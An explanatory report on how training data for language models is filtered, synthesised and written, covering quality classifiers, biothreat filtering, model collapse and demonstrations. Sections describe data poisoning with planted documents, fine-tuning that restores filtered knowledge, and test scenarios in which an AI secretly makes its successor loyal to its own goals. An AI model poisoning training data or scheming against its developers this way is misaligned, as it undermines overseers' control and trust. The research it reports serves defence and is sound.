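Critics say that quality filters encode the taste of the people who build them. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of banned words removed text in African American English far more often than text in white-aligned American English. Classifiers have related problems. In 2024, Li Lucy and colleagues studied web pages on which people described themselves, and found that some quality classifiers acted more like topic filters. They also found that language filters missed English from some parts of the world.

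FineWeb-Edu shows similar effects. Its classifier favoured pages about education and history over pages about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers than one trained on ordinary FineWeb, but worse at predicting tweets in African American English and Reddit posts. It was also worse at predicting posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which many developers would consider an advantage. A filter for educational style cannot separate abusive writing from merely informal writing.

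In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the role of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. FineWeb-Edu's average grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar Nvidia classifiers were affected more strongly. Depending on the classifier, 5% to just over 7% of the pages went from a clear rejection to a pass. Grades rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

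Some of that rise may be deserved, since a well-organised page can be better training text than a messy one with the same facts. But the problem seems to start with the model that supplied the original grades. Students graded 100 pages by the same criteria, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for a typical page could be smaller.

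Curators can reply that their filters produce better models, and the controlled experiments support them. These results are good evidence for filtering in general, but weaker evidence for removing what a particular filter removes, because few of the benchmarks test whether a model understands informal speech or knows much about travel. Ranking pages within topics, as the Olmo team did, prevents a classifier from removing whole subjects. It doesn't protect pages written in dialect, since a formal page about cooking can still outrank an informal one.

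Another remedy is to use several scores. For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues at Meituan trained a model to label each page with a topic and nine scores, including coherence, knowledge and practical helpfulness. They combined the scores for writing using a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1. Their sampling also favoured variety. They report an average gain of 1.8% over strong existing corpora for models with 3 billion weights. This suggests that variety need not lower benchmark scores. However, their model learned to score pages from grades given by GPT-4o, so the scores still reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

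### Languages other than English

Olmo 3's web text, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's corpus are all in English, and developers can't simply reuse their classifiers for other languages. A fastText classifier trained on English has learned weights for English words, which are useless for a page in Arabic. Developers have to find new training examples, and the choice of examples matters as much as it does in English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three Arabic classifiers trained on different examples. One agreed well with human labels, one moderately and one poorly.

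Developers can have a large multilingual model grade pages in many languages, then train a small classifier to predict the grades, as with FineWeb-Edu. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) checked such graders against human labels in 35 languages. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong grade but still put documents in roughly the right order. Its grades are therefore reliable enough for selecting the top tenth of documents in each language, but not for keeping everything graded 3 or higher.

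FineWeb2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, adapts its filtering thresholds to each one, so it doesn't filter Finnish text, with its long words, by limits designed for English. But adapting thresholds can't make up for a shortage of text. Keeping the best 10% works in English because trillions of tokens remain. If a language has 500 million tokens online, the same rule leaves 50 million, and a developer who wants more has to accept weaker pages or repeat the good ones.

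## Can harmful or planted material be kept out?

A good virology paper would pass every quality filter described so far, yet a developer may not want a model to learn from it. Most developers remove some text for safety. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that they usually apply a few simple rules, such as blocklists of web addresses and swear words, which remove only a small amount of harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, lists the removal of sexual content and personal data, and leaves detectors for specific harms to future work.

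Filters for dangerous knowledge are newer. The main worry is that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers can train a finished model to refuse such requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around refusals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and, as the University of Oxford (2025) points out, developers can't recall them. A model that never learned the material would be harder to misuse.

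### A keyword pass, then a classifier

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its filter targeted text related to biological threats. The filter searched for keywords before applying a classifier, because running the classifier on all 410 million pretraining documents would have taken much more computation than a keyword search.

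The first stage searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms, and the software kept these without further checks.

The second stage was a small classifier that scored the remaining documents by their content. The team trained it on papers that experts had sorted into threat-related and ordinary biology. They also had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise the same knowledge outside journals. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

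On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier was meant to keep those harmless documents in the training data, but the team preferred false alarms to misses and set its removal threshold at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, the two stages still removed a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

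Threat-related text that the classifier missed is harder to count. The 98% figure comes from a test set of mostly scientific papers, and the team didn't measure how much threat-related text remained in the real corpus. They also trained the classifier only on English.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, varying only how the data was filtered. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on biology related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never saw the options together, and the software compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer.

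| Filter | Threat-related, options shown | Threat-related, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored about the same on the threat-related questions as guessing would (25%), so they had essentially no useful knowledge of the subject. They did somewhat better with the options shown, perhaps because some wrong answers are implausible enough to eliminate without knowledge of the right one. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general ability, and the two-stage filter's small gain on the general tests may be due to chance.

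The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

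Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, overstated the result when he said in the University of Oxford's announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". According to the paper itself, 300 million tokens isn't much, and someone able to run a hundred training steps could probably run many more. Its better argument is that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous text would probably be harder to assemble.

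*DETER* (2026) gives more reason for caution. In its experiments, which used medicine as a harmless stand-in, a filtered model with about 1 billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Combining filtering with training the model to be bad at medical text raised that to 2.09 million tokens, which is still tiny. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer hard questions. Whether a model counts as "resistant to tampering" therefore depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

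### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, if the information is online.

Circuit breaking helped against harmful text supplied in the prompt, because it made models bad at using that text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

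A person who can find the right paper could also read it without a chatbot, though a model that explains the paper and helps apply it may still be of use to them. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from this weakness by offering everyone a filtered model and connecting the model to a restricted library only for approved biologists.

### Anthropic's test

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but they used a much smaller model, which scored 0.94, to save computing.

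Chen and colleagues found that filtering lowered a model's score on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing on the weapons-related questions, so these results are weak evidence of how filtering would affect a stronger model. The paper gives the model's size only as "medium".

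The team also tried a two-step filter, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked what the small model had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter, even though the two-step filter was expected to be more accurate. This is probably because the team had no labelled examples of real harmful documents, so it had evaluated the classifiers on documents written by Claude, which look different from real web pages.

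### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole article, even if only two sentences in a long article about farming discuss a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, again using medicine as the stand-in. Their classifier used the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" means different things in medicine and computing. They replaced medical tokens with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict them.

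In one study, researchers filtered medical text out of the training data for models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, removing individual tokens left a model about as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing. Models trained either way scored close to guessing on two medical exams, with little or no loss in other subjects, although token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology.

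Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, but 1.8 billion weights is still small, and the trend could reverse. A much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filters miss, or work it out from related facts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question.

When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but the model then learns less about other subjects. This loss was modest when the filtered subject was medicine, but it could be larger for weapons-related biology, because much of the same knowledge is needed to develop vaccines.

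### Does a model need to see toxic text?

In experiments reported in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, made models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. A model that can't recognise abuse is poorly suited to moderating content, and it may be harder to train later not to produce abuse.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested that last possibility by varying the amount of toxic text in pretraining. Models trained on more of it were more toxic at first, but they represented toxicity more distinctly inside the network, and standard methods for reducing toxic output worked better on them. Too much toxic text, however, could make models harder to correct.

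O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this differs from the results on biology because filtering affects knowledge and behaviour differently. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily produce them. But a model can produce an insult from ordinary words, so removing abusive pages removes examples of what to avoid without removing the ability to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

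Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this explanation. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. After this training, the model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, probably because it only had to detect unfamiliar words. The model trained on document-filtered data did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Developers therefore have good reason to filter dangerous facts, but should test a toxicity filter before assuming it helps.

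### Text about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or overthrow people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on it will learn that this is how an AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on corpora that differed in what they included about AI. The first corpus was ordinary web text. For the second, a keyword filter removed most discussion of AI, which took out over 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved well in one corpus and badly in the other.

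The team then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
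|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Adding bad examples made no difference in the other situations, and the filter removed both hopeful and gloomy writing about AI. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect a poor understanding of the questions.

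After the same post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Models given good examples lost 2 to 4 points on general benchmarks. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, so developers could try the method without repeating all of base training.

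OpenAI tried this in March 2026 on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training copies of the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad examples, then training them to reason. On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as one trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, they did not differ significantly on average.

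That is a serious problem for the idea but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and tested only one kind of example. The good results from bad examples also resemble the toxicity findings. Later training may discourage misbehaviour more easily if the model has already seen examples of it.

Critics said the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI escapes human control, might help to cause what it described. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which the group wrote before these experiments, argues that post-training has far more influence than stories in the corpus. It notes that Claude behaves like the assistant it was trained to be and not like a film robot. OpenAI's results mostly support that view, but Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the corpus can still matter when post-training is light or doesn't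 address the behaviour in question.

### Planted documents

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker could write pages intended to corrupt a future model. This is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the corpus, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small and roughly constant number of planted documents was enough to affect models across all the model and corpus sizes they tested. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They saw the same pattern when the planted text was in the data for later training. The experiments don't show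 that anyone has done this to a commercial model, or that a constant number would be enough for every kind of harm.

Several ordinary curation steps can reduce the risk, although developers mostly designed them for other purposes. Deduplication and quality filters probably remove many planted pages, but neither is designed to detect malicious intent. A safety classifier will catch a planted document only if the document resembles what the classifier was trained to find. None of these steps is a reliable defence, because a filter that removes 98% of unwanted text may still let through enough documents to affect the model.

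Controlling the sources is probably more useful. A developer can favour publishers it knows, record where each document came from, and limit how much it takes from sites that anyone can edit. If a model later behaves strangely, the team can use those records to trace suspect text, remove it and retrain. Midtraining and post-training data deserve the closest checks because they often come from outside contributors and are small enough to inspect much more thoroughly than a web crawl.

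## How much training text do models write?

When developers can't find enough of the text they want, they can have a model write it. The share of this synthetic text in training data varies widely, though it tends to be higher in midtraining than in pretraining.

| Model or corpus | Stage | Share that models wrote or rewrote |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Pretraining | No source labelled synthetic |
| *K2-V2* | Pretraining | About 4% |
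| Nemotron-CC, an open web corpus from Nvidia | Pretraining | About 30% |
| Phi-4, a 2024 model from Microsoft | Pretraining | About 55% |
| Olmo 3 | Midtraining | About 58% |
| *JoyAI-LLM Flash* | Midtraining | Over 60% |

The K2-V2 figure is an estimate. Documents with synthetic questions and answers make up about 16% of its pretraining mix, but each one starts with the original web page, and the published word counts suggest that a model wrote only about a quarter of the text in these documents. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has described how it rewrites text for training but has not said what share of its training text is rewritten.

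These figures cover only text that developers generated on purpose. Recent web crawls also contain pages that people produced with chatbots. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes such text as indistinguishable from real data, so even developers who generate no training text themselves can't be sure that all their data was written by humans.

### Four kinds of synthetic text

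In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page and is supposed to keep its facts. A rambling blog post about a failed loaf might become a short list of questions and answers about yeast. Nvidia rephrased two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC, as Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*

Models also write new questions and textbooks. For Olmo 3's midtraining, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions, and another model wrote 100 variations on each of the 7,500 practice problems in the MATH benchmark. Cosmopedia, a synthetic collection of 25 billion tokens, contains textbook chapters and stories on many topics. A model can make more errors when writing a chapter mostly from memory than when rewriting a page. The K2-V2 team based its questions closely on the source text, and when another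 model checked 8,000 documents, it found that the page fully supported over 95% of the question-and-answer pairs.

A third use is to produce instructions with answers. The best-known method is Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in December 2022. They started with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. Their software showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time and asked for more, discarded any too similar to existing ones, had GPT-3 write the answers, and added the results to the pool. This produced about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were correct. Training on them still made GPT-3 much better at following instructions, perhaps because even the wrong answers usually had the right form.

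Distillation means training one model to imitate the answers or reasoning of another, usually stronger, model. At the start of post-training, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from about 2.25 million examples, and other models wrote almost all the answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote most of the worked solutions in mathematics and code, while DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem in one programming set, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

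Answers copied from other models can carry over unwanted traits. The Olmo team removed answers that mentioned other AI developers, as well as reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Once Olmo 3 had finished the imitation stage, further training on reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made the model worse.

Developers increasingly use distilled reasoning before post-training. The K2-V2 team collected 250 million mathematics problems for midtraining and had two open-weight models solve them. K2-V2 solved no problems in AIME 2025, a hard US school competition, before midtraining and 47% afterwards. The team changed other data at the same time, so the worked solutions may not explain the whole gain. The developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash had DeepSeek V3.2 solve science and engineering problems and kept only solutions that matched a known answer or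 the majority of attempts.

### Who may copy a model's answers?

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily check either accusation, since the companies hold the logs.

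These rules are hard to enforce because they are contracts, and someone who trains on a public collection of ChatGPT's answers may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. Copyright helps little either, because US law doesn't protect text without a human author. Critics call companies hypocritical for training on other people's writing without permission and then forbidding others to train on their models' output. The companies could reply that a distilled chatbot competes directly with the original, much as Ross's search tool competed with Westlaw.

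Licences for open-weight models can also restrict the use of text the models write. The Olmo team wanted a collection of mathematics pages that Meta's Llama models had rewritten, but the Llama licence limited its use. The team had Qwen3 rewrite the same kind of pages with the same prompt, and in short trials the new version worked at least as well.

### Does rewriting improve web text?

Niklaus and colleagues ran the most thorough public comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each. In the main tests, half the training text was rewritten and half was ordinary web text, both drawn from FineWeb pages with high educational grades. They averaged each model's scores over 12 benchmarks.

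| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-graded FineWeb pages, not rewritten | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus tested | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as question-and-answer pairs | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as summaries | 13.0 |

All five kinds of rewriting beat the unaltered FineWeb pages, but only the kinds that added questions or problems beat DCLM. Similarly, when the Olmo team tried Nvidia's rewritten text, it found the question-and-answer pairs useful but left out the other four kinds because they did worse than natural text.

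Some of the gain probably comes from making the training text look more like the tests. Rewriting pages as tables greatly improved reading comprehension but lowered scores on HellaSwag, the test about everyday situations. Mixing in ordinary web text helped limit such losses. Models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for the mixture. According to Niklaus and colleagues, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also favours mixing because it can speed up training, even though synthetic text alone may be no better than natural text.

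Good rewriting doesn't seem to need a large model. Text from a Gemma model with 1 billion weights worked slightly better as training data than text from one with 27 billion. Variety mattered more than model size. In one check, Qwen3 began 7,619 of 10,000 mathematics rewrites with "Problem:". The small SmolLM2 model varied its openings and produced better training text, even though many of its solutions were incomplete. SmolLM2 generated FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in 14,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $29,000 at the price per chip-hour assumed for Olmo 3.

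Rewriting can also make mediocre web pages useful for training. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model with 2.7 billion weights, describes rewriting 84 billion tokens of such pages as textbooks and blog posts, which produced 73 billion tokens. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored higher for quality. This is useful for languages in which a strict quality filter would leave too little text.

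Commercial claims need more care. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports that a model with 3 billion weights trained on the company's rephrased text beat one with 8 billion trained on Cosmopedia, when both were trained on 180 billion tokens. But Cosmopedia is a weak baseline. It scored 10.3 in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, well below ordinary web text.

### How rare cases disappear

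If models keep learning from other models' text, errors can build up until the text they produce is useless. Researchers call this model collapse. The simplest cause is chance, which can lead to collapse even if every model learns its training data perfectly.

Suppose a model learns from 100 texts about bread, of which 90 are about wheat, nine about rye and one about teff, an Ethiopian grain. It then writes 100 new texts, choosing each grain at random with the same probabilities, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new texts is about teff is 0.99^100, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives teff a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain will write about it. If teff survives, it faces the same kind of risk in the next round. After ten rounds, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. One possible sequence looks like this:

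| Training text | Wheat | Rye | Teff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Written by model 1 | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| Written by model 2 | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Written by model 5 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Written by model 20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Rye can disappear in the same way, and the process stops only when every text is about one grain. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves this for such simple cases. In real models, imperfect learning adds more errors.

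They also trained a language model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, and its perplexity was 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model then wrote a replacement for the whole dataset, the next model was trained on that, and so on for nine generations. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles each time and trained for longer, performance declined only slightly.

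The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for commercial models. It used a tiny model, left the output unfiltered, and generated text with a search method that favours the most probable continuations, which removes unusual text faster than random sampling does.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

Developers don't normally delete their old data whenever a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the training text in each generation with adding to it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million weights on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier text, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the new text joined the old, they stayed as good or improved slightly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories,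 so this tests whether keeping the original data helps, rather than whether human writing has some special value.)

In the bread example, if the original 100 texts stay in the collection, the one about teff can never disappear, although chance may still change its share.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage for a simple statistical model. If synthetic data replaces the old data, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If data accumulates, the error added in generation i is proportional to 1/i². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times that of the first generation. In a test of real models on pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the models lost details such as glasses.

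Later, *Collapse or Thrive* also found that full replacement led to collapse in all three settings it examined, including language-model training. An earlier version of the work, *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, found that adding data instead prevented collapse in the same settings. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a theoretical study, keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work showing that the share of real data must stay high enough, so keeping some may not be sufficient.

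Other theorists are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an argument that adding data only delays collapse, and that each generation of models may need fresh human data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a model collapsed if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* applies the term to any model that does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A model that stops improving but never gets worse could therefore count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

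The 0.1% result is also hard to reconcile with practice if it applies to carefully made synthetic text. Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, and every mixture beat the best web corpus, with the highest scores at 60% to 80%. Their model rewrote human-written pages, which supplied information it might not have produced by itself. They tested only one round of rewriting, so the result can't rule out slower damage over many generations. But it suggests that developers should worry more about uncontrolled machine-written text in their crawls than about text they produce and test themselves.

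### Is human text running out?

Synthetic data matters partly because the supply of human text is limited. The best-known estimate of that supply comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Its 2024 version started with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, a number researchers can estimate from how many results the search engine reports for common words. At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, that is about 500 trillion tokens. Epoch reduced the total to account for low-quality text, then increased it because models can usefully train on good text several times. The result was an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

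Epoch then projected the growth of training sets and predicted that they would reach an amount equal to the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained models on more text than the models' size required. In a 2022 version, Epoch had predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, but researchers then found that well-filtered web pages could largely replace books and other edited sources.

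*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) cites Epoch's estimate to support the claim that demand already far exceeds the supply of good human text, which is a stronger claim than Epoch made. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of Epoch's central figure. The closed laboratories may have used more, but they don't publish their totals.

When text is limited, training on rephrased versions can teach a model more than repeating the original. Moonshot AI trained an early version of Kimi K2 on the same factual text ten times, and the model correctly answered 24% of a set of short factual questions. With ten different rewrites, each used once, the model answered 29% correctly. Rewriting can't add facts missing from both the original text and the rewriting model, so developers still need new human text about recent events and little-documented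 subjects.

In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses graded tasks, the model writes its own attempts, so developers can use a great deal of computing on a fairly small set of problems. They then need problems of the right difficulty and reliable ways to check the answers.

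## Who writes the examples, and how?

Post-training usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts with example answers for the model to imitate. In 2022, people wrote the demonstrations for OpenAI's first instruction-following models. By 2025, other models were writing almost all the answers that Olmo 3 learned to imitate. Developers still spend heavily on human work, but they increasingly pay specialists to do what models can't yet do reliably.

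### From prompt to training example

A demonstration starts with a prompt, which may come from a real user or from an annotator, a person who writes, compares or grades training examples. The annotator writes an answer by following written instructions. A reviewer then approves the answer, corrects it or sends it back. Here is an invented example:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Should I throw it out?" |
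| Instructions | Answer the question first. Give the reason. Mention any safety risk. Keep it short. |
| First draft | "No. The smell means the starter is hungry, so feed it more often." |
| Reviewer's comment | Correct, but say when a starter is unsafe. |
| Final answer | "No. The smell means the starter is hungry, so feed it more often. Do throw it out if you see mould or pink streaks." |

The training record usually contains only the prompt and the final answer, not an explanation of why that version is better. The model learns habits such as giving the answer first and mentioning risks because thousands of demonstrations share them.

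### OpenAI's forty contractors

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It tested candidates on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and replying to delicate prompts. It looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers and an average grade of 6 out of 7 for the replies.

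The demonstrations used 12,725 training prompts. Customers had typed 1,430 of them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models, which displayed a notice that the company might train on their text. The team removed personal details and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user. The contractors wrote the other 11,295, because few customers were giving GPT-3 direct instructions at the time. They invented some tasks and based others on uses people had described when applying for access.

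The contractors wrote less than these numbers suggest. They often wrote one instruction with several sample questions and answers, and software turned it into several training records by including different samples in each. For prompts that the contractors had written themselves, the median answer was 18 tokens, or about 13 words.

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and defer the difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request.

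Contractors preferred the model trained on demonstrations to the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Further training on comparisons between answers improved the model again.

### How many examples are enough?

OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred the model trained on the 12,725 demonstrations at least about 70% of the time. That test favoured OpenAI's own data, since the judges and the prompts came from the same sources as the demonstrations. But the public collections were also a poor match for what customers wanted, because they consisted largely of classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customer use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

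Meta came to a similar conclusion with the chat version of Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the team set aside millions of examples from other sources and got better results from a smaller number written by its vendors' annotators. The team stopped collecting these after 27,540. It then compared 180 human answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often just as good, so Meta decided to put more of its annotation effort into having people compare answers.

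In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a Llama model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 from an academic collection. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves in a consistent tone. They kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it scored at least 10, was neither very short nor very long, and was not written in the first person.

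Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. This second result is stronger evidence for careful selection because both models started from the same Llama base model.

In smaller experiments, ChatGPT graded answers for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no clear improvement. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that demonstrations mainly teach it which style and format to use. Consistent with this idea, LIMA failed in 15 of 42 replies in conversations when it had trained only on single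 questions and answers, and in one of 46 after the team added 30 conversations to the training data.

However, 1,000 examples can contain a lot of text. Going by the published average lengths, LIMA's answers total about 685,000 tokens, more than half of them from wikiHow. InstructGPT's answers total only about 555,000, even though there are many more of them. Just 13 of LIMA's examples showed how to handle harmful requests, and the model responded unsafely to four of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

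These experiments mostly relied on preference ratings from people or ChatGPT, so they are good evidence about style but weaker evidence about difficult skills. Developers use far more examples to teach long reasoning, including 2.25 million for Olmo 3.

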